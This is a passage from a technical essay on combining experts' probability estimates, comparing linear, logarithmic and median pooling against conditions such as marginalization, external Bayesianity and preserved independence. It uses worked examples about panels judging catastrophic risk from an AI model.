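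Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, define a geometric pool only relative to a stated list of outcomes, because the rescaling depends on that list. Their results also show that the most useful list may not be the obvious one. Suppose two experts initially consider every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Each then watches a separate set of 998 trials of a device. One sees no failures and the other sees 19, so their probabilities that the next trial will fail are 0.1% and 2%.

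The logarithmic pool of those two answers is 0.45%. If the experts logarithmically pool their probabilities for each possible failure rate, then use the result to predict the next trial, they get 1.05%, the same as the linear pool of their two answers. An expert who had seen all 1,996 trials would say 1.0%. Logarithmic pooling works well here when applied to the possible failure rates, which are what the experts have evidence about, but poorly when applied to just "failure" and "no failure".

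### Steps that multiply

Linear pooling has its own problem when a catastrophe requires several steps. Suppose someone must attempt an attack and the attempt must succeed. One expert gives a 10% probability that someone will attempt it and a 1% probability that an attempt would succeed. The other gives 1% and 10%, so both put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%.

Averaging the experts' probabilities gives 5.5% for each step and a product of 0.3025%. This is three times the probability on which the experts agree, and just above a 0.3% threshold. Logarithmic pooling gives 3.24% for each step and a product of 0.105%. This product stays close to 0.1% because the logarithmic pool is close to the geometric mean for rare events, and the product of two geometric means is the geometric mean of the products.

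The error from averaging the experts' probabilities at each step grows with the number of steps. If one expert gives four steps 10%, 1%, 10% and 1%, and another gives them 1%, 10%, 1% and 10%, both imply an overall probability of one in a million. Multiplying the four averages gives about nine in a million.

Averaging by step can also give too low a figure. If one expert answers 10% for both of two steps and the other answers 1% for both, their totals are 1% and 0.01%, which average 0.505%. Averaging each step and multiplying the results gives 0.3025% again, because the step averages don't show which answers came from the same expert. The result is too high if the experts who think one step likely tend to think the other unlikely, and too low if the same experts tend to give high answers for both.

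The mismatch can be worse with medians. If a third expert who answers 10% for both steps joins the original pair, the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying the two medians gives 1%. The median of the three experts' overall probabilities is still 0.1%.

For the original pair, a linear pool of the totals gives 0.1%, so the error comes from averaging each step separately with equal weights. To get 0.1% from the steps, a panel must weight each expert's probability of success by that expert's probability of an attempt. The expert who gave an attempt a 10% chance then gets ten times the weight of the one who gave it 1%, and the pooled chance of success is 1.82% instead of 5.5%. Multiplying 1.82% by the pooled chance of an attempt, 5.5%, gives 0.1%.

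Averaging by step can also make the result depend on the order of the steps. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, one person gives a first event a probability of 20%, and a second event 40% if the first happens and 60% if it does not. Another person gives the first event 80%, and the second 80% if the first happens and 30% if it does not. Averaging these figures gives a 30% probability that both events happen. Averaging the same beliefs starting from the second event gives 33.3%. The average of the two people's own probabilities that both events happen is 36%.

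Pennock and Wellman prove that if a rule pools each step separately, keeps any probability the experts agree on and doesn't just copy one expert, its result must sometimes depend on the order of the steps. Avoiding this would require both marginalization and external Bayesianity, its counterpart for updating on evidence, and those two conditions conflict. Logarithmic pooling by step is therefore not exactly consistent either, although the discrepancy is small in the attack example, where pooling over the three outcomes of no attempt, a failed attempt and a successful one gives 0.103% instead of 0.105%.

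### Independence between steps

Suppose one expert gives two steps probabilities of 10% and 1%, and another gives them 1% and 10%. Both believe the steps are independent, meaning that one happening does not change the probability of the other. Linear pooling gives each step 5.5%, but it gives both steps together 0.1%, not the 0.3025% that independence would require. In the pooled forecast, each step therefore makes the other less likely, although neither expert believes this.

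Linear pooling often fails to preserve independence that the experts agree on. Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem, which they trace to work by Laddaga and by Lehrer and Wagner, about linear pools of two experts with nonzero weights. If both experts consider two events independent, the events are independent in the pool only if the experts agree on the probability of at least one of them.

The lost independence can be reasonable. For someone who doesn't know which of the two experts to believe, an attempt is evidence for the one who thought attempts more likely. That expert also thought success less likely, so the attempt is a reason to expect failure. But if the panel wants to report what its members agree on, the pool misrepresents them.

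Logarithmic pooling over all four combinations of two events preserves their independence. In Pennock and Wellman's example, one person gives each of two independent events a probability of 50%, and another gives them 80% and 60%. The linear pool gives a 36.5% probability that both occur, but its probabilities for the separate events multiply to 35.75%. The logarithmic pool gives 66.7% and 55.1% for the separate events and 36.7% for both, which is their product.

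This protection can disappear if a third event depends on the other two. Suppose the chance of detecting an attack depends on both the attacker's skill and the target's defenses, and all the experts consider skill and defenses independent. Logarithmic pooling over all combinations of the three will usually make skill and defenses dependent in the pooled distribution. This happens for the same reason as with kinds of catastrophe. Disagreement about detection shrinks the geometric means by different amounts for different combinations of skill and defenses.

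Christian Genest and Wagner studied rules where the pooled odds between two outcomes depend only on the experts' answers about those two. They proved in 1987 that, with at least five outcomes, such a rule can preserve every independence the experts agree on only if it copies one expert. Dietrich and List doubt that every such agreement deserves protection, because some are numerical coincidences. They suggest protecting only the independence that reflects how events cause one another.

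Experts who call two steps of an attack independent are usually making that kind of causal claim. A panel can keep the claim in its written analysis and still avoid the errors that come from averaging each step across experts if it first multiplies each expert's step probabilities together and then pools the products.

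## What happens when all the experts learn the same evidence?

Suppose a company has pooled a panel's estimates of the risk from an AI model, and a safety test then gives a worrying result. The company can update the pooled figure using the result, or it can ask each expert to update and then pool the new answers. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if the two orders always give the same figure. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) credits the idea to Albert Madansky, who studied it in 1964.

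The condition applies only when all the experts agree on the strength of the evidence. For a yes/no event, they must all use the same likelihood ratio, however much they disagree about the event's probability.

### One update in two orders

Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of 10% and another gives it 0.1%. Both then learn a test result that they agree is ten times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't, so each expert's odds are multiplied by ten. The first expert's odds go from 1/9 to 10/9, a probability of 52.6%. The second expert's odds go from 1/999 to 10/999, a probability of about 0.99%.

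| Rule (equal weights) | Pool before the evidence | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.05% | 34.7% | 26.8% |
| Logarithmic | 1.04% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Logarithmic pooling passes because it averages log-odds. The evidence adds the same amount to each expert's log-odds, so it adds that amount to their average too. Linear pooling averages probabilities, and the same evidence moves the first expert's probability by 42.6 percentage points and the second's by 0.9.

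If the company had a threshold of 30%, its decision would depend on the order. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, recall Howard Raiffa's 1968 warning that people could exploit this by insisting that the group pool its opinions before the result of an experiment is known. They also repeat Christian Genest's practical point that an externally Bayesian panel doesn't need to meet again after new data come in, because anyone can apply the evidence to the old figure.

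A group that breaks the condition can also lose money for certain. Before the test, the linear pool implies that a ticket paying $100 if the event happens would be worth $34.70 if the test gave the worrying result. A bookmaker could sell the group that ticket for $34.70, with a refund if the result never comes. If it does come and the experts update and pool again, they will value the ticket at $26.80 and sell it back at that price. The group then loses $7.90 whether or not the event happens, and a small side bet on the test result lets the bookmaker profit even if the ticket is refunded. Dietrich (2019), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, calls the failure "a death penalty for the averaging rule" and notes that Russell and colleagues used this type of betting argument in 2015.

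That verdict is harsh for rare events. When every probability is small, updating is almost the same as multiplying each probability by the likelihood ratio, so the linear pool is nearly the same whether the experts update before or after pooling. For the five-expert example panel, a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a linear pool of 5.1% if the panel pools first and 4.7% if it updates first. The order also matters little when the evidence makes the event less likely. If the result had divided the two experts' odds by ten, the linear pool would have been 0.53% with pooling first and 0.55% with updating first. The order matters a great deal only when the evidence is strong enough to make some expert think the event fairly likely. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the example panel's linear pool is 84% if the panel pools first and 56% if it updates first.

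### Genest's theorem

*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the only externally Bayesian rule is logarithmic pooling with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

Faria and Smith state the conditions. The experts must be pooling opinions about a continuous quantity, such as a failure rate that could be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Before the final rescaling, the pooled density at each value must also depend only on the experts' densities at that value, and the same formula must apply at every value.

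In the 1986 paper by Genest and colleagues, the formula can differ from one value to another. The paper also covers many lists of separate outcomes, provided at least four have a nonzero probability. This gives a slightly larger family of rules. The weights must still sum to one, but some can be negative, and the rule can multiply each outcome's probability by a fixed factor before rescaling. For example, a panel could always double the probability of a biological catastrophe at that step.

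The unanimity condition rules out the fixed factors, because they would change probabilities that all the experts agreed on. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, rejects negative weights because they can make the pool rank one outcome above another when every expert ranks them the other way.

**The weights must sum to one so that the panel counts the evidence exactly once.** Suppose the evidence has a likelihood of L under some outcome. If the experts update first, each of them multiplies that outcome's probability by L before rescaling. Logarithmic pooling then raises each expert's figure to the power of their weight, so the evidence contributes

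L^w₁ × L^w₂ × … × L^wₙ = L^(w₁+w₂+…+wₙ)

If the panel pools its probabilities logarithmically and then updates on the evidence, a likelihood ratio of L multiplies the pooled odds by L. Having each expert update before pooling gives the same result for all evidence only if the weights sum to one. With two experts weighted 1/4 each, updating first would make a likelihood ratio of 10 count as only √10, or about 3.2. With weights of 1 each, it would count as 100. Extremizing, which multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor above one to move the result away from 50%, fails for the same reason. With weights that sum to one and a factor of 1.5, the panel would treat a likelihood ratio of 10 as about 32.

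These theorems rely heavily on the requirement that each outcome's pooled figure depend only on the experts' figures for that outcome, which Faria and Smith call "strong and rather arbitrary". Roche describes a family of rules without this requirement. The panel chooses one outcome as a reference, pools the ratio of every other outcome's probability to the reference's, and can use different weights for each ratio. The rule is externally Bayesian if the weights for each ratio sum to one.

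Such a rule can give experts extra weight in their own fields, which linear pooling could not do without producing probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In the earlier example, a biologist gave 9% to a biological catastrophe, 1% to a cyber catastrophe and 90% to neither, and a security researcher gave 1%, 9% and 90%. If "neither" is the reference and each expert has a 90% weight in their own field, the pool is 6.9% for each kind of catastrophe and 86.2% for neither, which adds up to 100%. The total for catastrophe is 13.8%, more than the 10% that both experts gave, which is reasonable if each knows most about the danger they rate higher. However, the result depends on which outcome the panel chose as the reference.

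### Why the theorem does not settle yes/no questions

Many panels answer a single yes/no question, and Genest's theorem doesn't cover that case. With only two outcomes, evidence of agreed strength adds the same constant c to every expert's log-odds. If x₁, …, xₙ are the experts' log-odds and F is the pooled log-odds, external Bayesianity requires only that

F(x₁ + c, …, xₙ + c) = F(x₁, …, xₙ) + c

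The average of the log-odds meets this requirement, but so do many other rules. The median does, because the evidence adds the same amount to every expert's log-odds, which leaves the same expert in the middle. When the likelihood ratio is 10, expert C in the example panel goes from 0.1% to 0.99%, and so does the median. If the panel has an even number of experts, the median must be the midpoint of the two middle answers in log-odds, because the midpoint in probability fails in the same way as linear pooling. Trimmed means of the log-odds also meet the requirement, because the update doesn't change which experts are highest and lowest.

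Even a rule that behaves much like linear pooling can pass. If a panel takes the arithmetic mean of the experts' odds, multiplying everyone's odds by ten multiplies the mean by ten. For the example panel, this rule gives 0.540%, almost the same as the linear pool's 0.534%. Its defect is that averaging the odds that the event happens gives a different answer from averaging the odds that it doesn't. For the experts at 10% and 0.1%, the first method gives a 5.3% probability that the event happens, and the second gives a 99.8% probability that it doesn't, so the two add up to 105%. The panel would have to decide in advance which odds to average.

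External Bayesianity therefore gives the example panel no reason to report the logarithmic pool of 0.159% rather than the median of 0.1%, or even 0.54%. Choosing the geometric mean of the odds on a yes/no question requires a further argument.

The condition exposes a problem with flooring. Suppose expert A answers 0% and the panel uses a floor of 0.01%. If the panel applies the floor, pools logarithmically and then updates on a likelihood ratio of 10, it gets 1.37%. If the experts update first, A's answer stays at 0%, the panel then raises it to 0.01%, and the pool is 0.87%. A panel that needs a floor should apply it once, to the original answers.

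With more than two outcomes, the median can give different results depending on whether the panel pools or updates first. Suppose a third expert, who gives 1% to each kind of catastrophe and 98% to neither, joins the biologist and the security researcher. All three then learn something ten times as likely under either kind of catastrophe as under neither. If the panel takes the median for each outcome, rescales and then updates, the total probability of catastrophe is 18.2%. If the experts update before the panel takes medians and rescales, it is 26.4%.

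### Should the evidence change the experts' weights?

Alex Mennen, whose A, B, C example showed logarithmic pooling breaking marginalization, thinks external Bayesianity is undesirable in a rule with fixed, equal weights. If two experts gave the evidence different probabilities before it arrived, its arrival is information about which of them to trust. A panel that keeps weighting them equally ignores that information.

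Suppose both experts think the worrying test result has a 50% chance of appearing if the event is going to happen and a 5% chance if it isn't. The expert who gives the event a 10% chance then gives the result a probability of 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5%, which is 9.5%. The expert who gives the event a 0.1% chance gives the result a probability of about 5.0%. If the result appears, the first expert has predicted it better, having given it almost twice the probability that the second did.

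Multiplying each expert's weight by the probability they gave the evidence, and rescaling, changes the weights from 50% each to about 65% and 35%. The linear pool of the updated answers is then

0.653 × 52.6% + 0.347 × 0.99% = 34.7%

The panel gets exactly this result by pooling first. A linear pool's updated probability is its probability for "event and evidence" divided by its probability for the evidence. Both are weighted averages of the experts' probabilities, so their ratio is a weighted average of the experts' updated probabilities, with each original weight multiplied by that expert's probability for the evidence. Linear pooling fails external Bayesianity only because that condition requires the weights to stay fixed.

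If all the experts gave the evidence the same probability, the weights would stay the same, and linear pooling would give the same result whether the experts pooled before or after updating. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Consensus in Motion* and illustrate it with three people who are all 70% sure that an aging population is straining healthcare and pensions. They give probabilities of 60%, 50% and 30% that this is true and that the country also needs new immigration policies. If they learn that the population is causing this strain, their linear pool for the need for new policies is 66.7% either way.

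This exception can't apply to the two experts in the test example. They agree on how likely the result is with and without the event but disagree about how likely the event is, so they must give the result different probabilities.

Reweighting has the opposite effect on logarithmic pooling. With weights of 65% and 35%, the logarithmic pool of the updated answers is 17.8%, not 9.5%. Mennen concludes that logarithmic pooling handles updates correctly only if the panel ignores what the evidence shows about the experts.

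Jaime Sevilla, who defends logarithmic pooling, replied that pooling itself provides no new evidence about the experts. Mennen answered that the new information about the experts comes from the evidence they update on. Sevilla also values external Bayesianity because it makes the panel look like a single Bayesian reasoner with one consistent set of starting beliefs.

Much of this disagreement is about what the weights mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* justifies linear pooling with a case where one expert has the right model and nobody knows which. There, a weight is the probability that a given expert is the right one, so the evidence should change it by Bayes' rule. If a weight is only an expert's share in a compromise, the evidence doesn't change it. Reweighting a logarithmic pool would count the evidence twice, because both experts have already multiplied their odds by ten. Moving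 weight towards the higher answer as well multiplies the pooled odds by about 21.

For rare catastrophes, the argument often has little effect on the numbers. If everyone in the example panel agreed on how likely the result was with and without a catastrophe, a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise expert E's weight only from 20% to 22.5%. Years without a catastrophe would change the weights even more slowly, as the earlier track-record calculation showed.

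A stronger version of the objection concerns evidence about the experts' skill in general. Faria and Smith report Dennis Lindley's complaint that a logarithmic pool needs everyone to fix the weights in advance, although later evidence may show who forecasts better. Their own method lets the panel use different weights for different factors, and those weights can depend on what it has learned about earlier factors, but the experts must agree on which factors influence which. The method also has a weaker guarantee, since pooling before updating gives the same result as pooling afterwards only for evidence that leaves the agreed structure intact.

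Sevilla's *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* also shows a limit on how often experts can agree on the strength of evidence. Suppose the biologist and the security researcher both accept that a new finding is ten times as likely under a biological catastrophe as under a cyber catastrophe or no catastrophe. If the outcomes are merged into any catastrophe against none, the likelihood ratio is 9.1 for the biologist, who thinks a catastrophe would probably be biological, and 1.9 for the security researcher. External Bayesianity therefore applies to their full list of outcomes but not to the merged question. A panel that wants to update its pooled figure later should keep outcomes separate wherever the evidence treats them differently.

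### Evidence that only some experts have

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that everyone sees, but one expert may have read a confidential report that the others haven't. Dietrich sorts the cases by who learns the evidence and whether it is an event on the group's list.

If the group has probabilities for every kind of weather, learning that it will not snow removes some outcomes. But the group has no probability for what the radio will broadcast, so it has to treat a radio forecast of rain as a set of likelihoods, one for each kind of weather.

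Dietrich finds which rules let the group update properly in each case. The results assume at least three outcomes, including at least one that no expert has ruled out. They also assume that small changes in the answers never make the pool jump, and that if everyone thinks all outcomes equally likely, so does the group. (The rule that no method can handle every case in the last row needs neither of these last two assumptions.)

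| Who learns the evidence | Evidence removes outcomes from the list | Evidence changes the odds between outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Logarithmic, at least one weight above zero | Logarithmic, weights sum to one |
| One expert | Logarithmic, every weight above zero | Multiply the experts' probabilities, so every weight is one |
| Any number of experts | Logarithmic, every weight above zero | No rule works |

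Linear pooling doesn't appear in the table. The right-hand column also shows a limit of ordinary logarithmic pooling. Suppose only the expert at 10% sees the test result. Their odds rise tenfold, but because they have a weight of one half, the pooled odds rise only by a factor of √10, taking the pooled probability from 1.04% to 3.2%. If the group used the result fully, the pooled probability would rise to 9.5%, as it does when both experts see the result.

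Giving each expert a weight of one would fix this, but it would count shared evidence twice. It would also produce strangely low probabilities on a panel like this one. Multiplying the odds of the experts at 10% and 0.1% gives 0.011%, far below both answers, because the rule treats each low answer as separate evidence against the event.

Which row applies depends on the panel. The first row roughly describes experts who have all read the same test reports but interpret them differently. Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, argues that ordinary linear and logarithmic pooling suit such groups better than groups whose members have different information. If several people are each 70% sure of a claim for separate reasons, the group may have grounds to be much more than 70% sure.

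In one setting, logarithmic pooling does combine private information perfectly. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, assume that all the experts start from the same probabilities and that each then learns, correctly, that some outcomes are impossible. For example, someone rolls a fair die and tells one expert that the number is even and the other that it is at most three. The first expert gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of one third each, and the second does the same for 1, 2 and 3. Only 2 has a nonzero probability from both, so the logarithmic pool correctly gives it 100%. The linear pool gives 2 only one third, and gives one sixth to each of 1, 3, 4 and 6, each of which one of the experts knows to be impossible.

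This contradicts the claim in *Average probabilities, not log odds* that averaging log-odds is never correct. It also turns the rule's best-known weakness, that a single answer of zero forces the pool to zero, into an advantage. But it offers little support for using logarithmic pooling on panels that disagree about catastrophes, because those experts don't share a starting point and rarely rule anything out. The result also depends on pooling the full list of outcomes. If the two experts are asked only whether the number is 2, both answer one third, and the logarithmic pool is also one third.

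### Why no useful rule meets both conditions

Linear pooling satisfies marginalization, and logarithmic pooling satisfies external Bayesianity. With three or more outcomes, only a dictatorial rule, which always returns the same expert's probabilities, satisfies both.

Only linear pooling with fixed weights satisfies both marginalization and unanimity. But updating a linear pool on evidence multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave the evidence. If two experts both have some weight, there is always evidence to which they gave different probabilities and after which they still disagree. Pooling before updating then gives a different result from updating before pooling, so the two orders always agree only if one expert has all the weight.

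The example of the biologist and the security researcher shows this with three outcomes. The biologist gave a 91% probability that there would be no biological catastrophe, and the security researcher gave 99%. If both learn that a biological catastrophe is impossible, linear pooling gives a 5.3% probability of a cyber catastrophe when the panel pools before updating and 5.1% when the experts update first. Logarithmic pooling gives 3.2% in either order, but it has already lowered the total probability of catastrophe, on which the experts agreed. The example needs three outcomes because with only two, ruling one out would leave the experts nothing to disagree about, and there would be no outcomes to merge by marginalization.

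*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) lists this pair of conditions among combinations that only dictatorship satisfies. It also shows that dictatorship meets ten of the conditions it considers. It remarks that a rule can therefore satisfy many conditions without being useful, which makes counting them a poor way to choose a rule.

A panel can avoid the conflict by letting the weights change. Linear pooling with Mennen's reweighting keeps every total consistent and gives the same answer whether the panel pools before or after updating on the evidence. But the panel then needs to record how probable each expert thought each piece of evidence was before it arrived, and few panels ask for that.

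The table below compares the three rules on all the conditions so far, for panels in which at least two experts have nonzero weight. When the number of experts is even, the median is the midpoint of the two middle experts' log-odds. With three or more outcomes, the panel pools each listed outcome, then adds the results where it needs a total. "Updated weights" are the experts' weights, each multiplied by the probability that expert gave the evidence.

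| Question | Condition | Linear | Logarithmic | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no event | Pooled probabilities add up to 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes/no event | Unanimity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes/no event | External Bayesianity, fixed weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes/no event | Same result in either order, updated weights | Yes | No | No |
| Three or more outcomes | Pooled probabilities add up to 100% | Yes | Yes | No |
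| Three or more outcomes | Unanimity when experts agree on everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three or more outcomes | Unanimity when experts agree on one total | Yes | No | No |
| Three or more outcomes | Marginalization | Yes | No | No |
| Three or more outcomes | External Bayesianity, fixed weights | No | Yes | No |
| Three or more outcomes | Same result in either order, updated weights | Yes | No | No |
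| Four combinations of two events | Keeps the events independent if all experts do | No | Yes | No |

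## Under what assumptions is each rule correct?

Each rule fails at least one of the consistency conditions, so those conditions don't determine how to pool answers to a single yes/no question. Another approach is to describe how the experts arrived at their probabilities and work out what someone who knew this would conclude. Each rule is correct under some such description, so choosing a rule means assuming something about why the experts disagree.

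### One expert has the right model

Linear pooling is correct when each expert reports the probability implied by their own model of the world, exactly one model is right, and nobody knows which. Each expert's weight is the probability that their model is right. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, the pooled probability is 55%.

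If the five experts in the example panel are equally likely to have the right model, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.534%. Three quarters of that comes from expert E, which is reasonable here because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 2% adds 0.4 percentage points whatever the other four models imply. The logarithmic pool of 0.159% and the median of 0.1% are both too low.

This argument requires one of the five models to be right. If there is a 20% chance that all five are wrong, and the risk would then be 5%, the overall risk rises from 0.534% to 1.4%.

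### Each expert has separate evidence

The answer is very different if every expert has valid evidence that the others lack. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes a basket with a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that lands heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster gives a 2/3 probability that the chosen coin is two-headed. The correct combined probability is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but it is 4/5 if they saw different flips, because two heads are four times as likely with the two-headed coin.

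The forecasters' reports are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both. In the second case, the right answer is also higher than both reports, so no linear pool, logarithmic pool or median can produce it.

When the experts share a prior and their evidence is independent, their evidence adds up in log-odds. The evidence must be independent both if the event is going to happen and if it isn't. If x₀ is the log-odds of the prior and x₁, …, xₙ are the experts' log-odds, then

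pooled log-odds = x₀ + (x₁ − x₀) + … + (xₙ − x₀)

Each bracket is one expert's evidence, and the formula counts the prior once. With a prior of 50%, x₀ is zero and the formula multiplies the experts' odds, so two reports of 80% combine to 94%. With any other prior, multiplying the odds would count the prior once for every expert.

Evidence from different observations isn't always independent in this sense. In an example from Neyman, a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and both give a probability of 2/3 that tomorrow's flip will be heads. If they saw different flips, the right answer is 3/4, but the formula gives 4/5. Each flip is evidence about tomorrow's flip only because it is evidence about the coin's chance of heads, so the second flip partly repeats what the first showed.

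For a rare catastrophe, the bigger problem is that the result depends heavily on the prior. With five experts, a prior ten times lower makes the pooled odds about 10,000 times higher. If the example panel started from a prior of 0.1%, the formula gives 1.0%. If it started from 0.01%, all five experts must have found evidence that the catastrophe is coming, and the formula gives 99%. If it started from 1%, four of the five must have found evidence against it, and the formula gives about one in a million.

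The person doing the pooling often doesn't know the prior. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) proposes a rule for this situation that needs only two experts' reports and one parameter. But someone still has to choose the parameter, and the reports don't show what it should be.

### Partly shared evidence and extremizing

Most experts share some of their evidence. Neyman analyzes a model in which each expert sees a signal that follows a bell curve and tends to be higher if the event is going to happen. If all the signals are equally informative and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the best answer is

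pooled log-odds = x₀ + k × (average log-odds − x₀), where k = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

Neyman assumes a prior of 50%, but measuring everything from x₀ extends the result to other priors. If the signals are independent, ρ is 0 and k is n, which gives the addition formula. If the signals are identical, ρ is 1 and k is 1, which gives the logarithmic pool. For five experts whose signals have a correlation of 0.5, k is 5/3.

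| Shared prior | Independent evidence (ρ = 0) | Partly shared evidence (ρ = 0.5) | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1.0% | 0.159% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.22% | 0.159% |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.047% | 0.159% |

The main theoretical reason for extremizing is that averaging counts five separate pieces of evidence as one piece of average strength. The average therefore stays too close to the prior, and a factor k above one corrects this.

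Extremizing usually moves the result away from 50%, which makes sense only if the experts' prior was near 50%. For rare events, extremizing without a stated prior can therefore move the answer in the wrong direction. With a factor of 1.5, it lowers the example panel's logarithmic pool from 0.159% to 0.0064%, less than a third of the lowest expert's answer. If the panel's prior was 0.01%, the same factor should raise the pool to 0.63%. The two results differ about a hundredfold, and only the second is above the earlier example's 0.3% threshold for withholding a model.

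Satopää and colleagues derive a similar formula from a model with many small pieces of evidence for and against an event. The event happens if the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it, and each forecaster sees only part of the evidence. If two forecasters each see 30% of it, the right factor, applied on a scale similar to log-odds, is typically about 2.6 if they have no evidence in common, 1.5 if they have half in common and 1 if they have all of it in common. The factor should be higher for large, diverse panels and lower for people who work together or use the same sources. The model also implies that a little extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt whenever the forecasters have different information, but this conclusion doesn't apply to rare catastrophes because the model sets the prior at 50%.

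Extremizing overcounts evidence when the experts share more of it than the factor allows for, for example if they have all read the same test reports. Discussion causes the same problem, because each expert's second answer already includes what they learned from the others. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who each flip a coin once, pool by multiplying their probabilities, and then flip and pool again. One sees heads then tails, and the other sees tails twice. They end up with the beliefs of someone who saw six flips, two of them heads, although there were only four flips, one of them heads. A panel that extremizes should therefore use the answers its members gave before they talked.

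### When the logarithmic pool is exactly right

The bell-curve model gives little reason to use the logarithmic pool when experts disagree. Under this model, the pool is exact only if all the experts have the same evidence, in which case they would all give the same probability and any average would return it. If well-calibrated experts with a common prior disagree, they must have different evidence, and the logarithmic pool counts too little of it.

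The logarithmic pool is exact for experts who disagree if they exaggerate their evidence by the right amount. Tammet and colleagues consider two sources with independent evidence that each report twice the log-odds their evidence justifies. If the evidence justifies odds of 4 to 1, the source reports 16 to 1. Averaging the two reported log-odds cancels the exaggeration and gives the sum of the justified values. If the prior isn't 50%, each source must instead double its movement away from the prior in log-odds. Five experts would have to exaggerate fivefold, and there is no obvious reason why experts would become more overconfident as their panel grows.

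Logarithmic pooling is also exactly right for a panel that wants to average its data. Suppose two testers start from the same prior distribution over an AI model's failure rate. One sees 12 failures in 20 tasks, the other sees 18 in 20, and each updates on their own result. The logarithmic pool of their distributions is what someone with the same prior would believe after seeing 15 failures in 20. The two testers together saw 30 failures in 40 tasks, so the pool has the right failure rate but understates the amount of evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that this loss has a benefit, because the proportion of failures stays right however often the testers run new tests and pool again. This argument applies to distributions over failure rates, but most panels report only a single probability.

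### Every expert is estimating the same number, with errors

A more natural defense of the logarithmic pool is to assume that there is a single best-supported probability and that each expert's answer differs from it by a random error. The mean of the log-odds is then a sensible estimate if the errors average zero in log-odds, while the linear pool is sensible if they average zero in probability. Errors that average zero in log-odds are much more plausible for rare events, because an expert can overestimate a 0.1% risk by two percentage points but can't underestimate it by that much. An estimate built by multiplying many uncertain factors would also have roughly normally distributed errors in log-odds.

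Whether to use the mean or the median of the log-odds depends on how common large errors are. If errors are normally distributed, the mean is better, and the median's variance is about 43% higher than the mean's with five experts and about 57% higher with a large panel. If large errors are more common, the median can be better. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the mean's variance is 14% higher than the median's with five experts and twice as high with a large panel. The mean's variance is almost six times the median's in a large panel where one expert in ten has errors spread ten times as widely as everyone else's. If errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, the mean of a thousand answers is no more reliable than a single answer, while the median keeps improving as experts are added.

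These comparisons assume that errors in both directions are equally likely. If experts tend to make large errors in one direction, such as forgetting a route to catastrophe, the mean and the median converge to different values as the panel grows, and both may be wrong.

Even if the errors follow a bell curve, the panel should report a probability somewhat higher than the logarithmic pool. The log-odds of the example panel have a standard deviation of 1.85, so their mean could easily be off by 0.8 in either direction. Raising the log-odds by 0.8 changes the probability more than lowering them by 0.8 does, so averaging over this uncertainty raises the answer from 0.159% to about 0.22%.

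Satopää and colleagues doubt that errors of this kind explain much real disagreement. The model assumes that forecasters apply the same method to the same data and make many small mistakes. Their paper also reports a result by Ranjan and Gneiting that averages of well-calibrated forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. Satopää and colleagues prefer to attribute disagreement to differences in information, including information that everyone has but not everyone uses. Two people who hear the same campaign speech may reach different forecasts because one listened to the arguments and the other watched the crowd. Combining their forecasts can then reveal more than either person knew.

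### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues measured how much a bettor loses by using a rule in the wrong situation. They simulated ten worlds, each with a known process for producing two reports and an outcome, and ran each for 100,000 rounds. In every round, the bettor puts a share of their wealth equal to the pooled probability on the event and the rest against it, at even odds. The study compared the average growth of the bettor's wealth, in bits (one bit is a doubling), with that of a bettor who knows the true probability given the reports. The table shows the growth lost per round in the first five worlds.

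| How the reports arise | Correct rule | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two readings applies | Linear | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, prior of 50% | Multiplied odds | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log-odds | Logarithmic | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Two independent attempts at a task | Chance that either succeeds | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.269 |
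| Two attempts, one succeeding only if the other does | Higher of the two | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.118 |

A loss of 0.089 bits per round leaves the bettor with about half as much as the informed bettor after ten rounds, and about 1/478 as much after a hundred. Multiplying the odds without correcting for the prior also loses 0.056 bits when the prior is 30%.

Using the linear pool when the logarithmic pool's assumptions hold, or the reverse, does little harm only if the experts' reports are moderate. If one expert says 0.02%, the other says 2%, and exactly one of them is right, the same calculation gives a loss of about 0.012 bits from using the logarithmic pool, compared with 0.002 in the table. This understates the problem, because the loss is an average over many rounds in which nothing happens. If the catastrophe happens, a bettor who used the logarithmic pool has only a fifth as much money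 left as one who used the linear pool.

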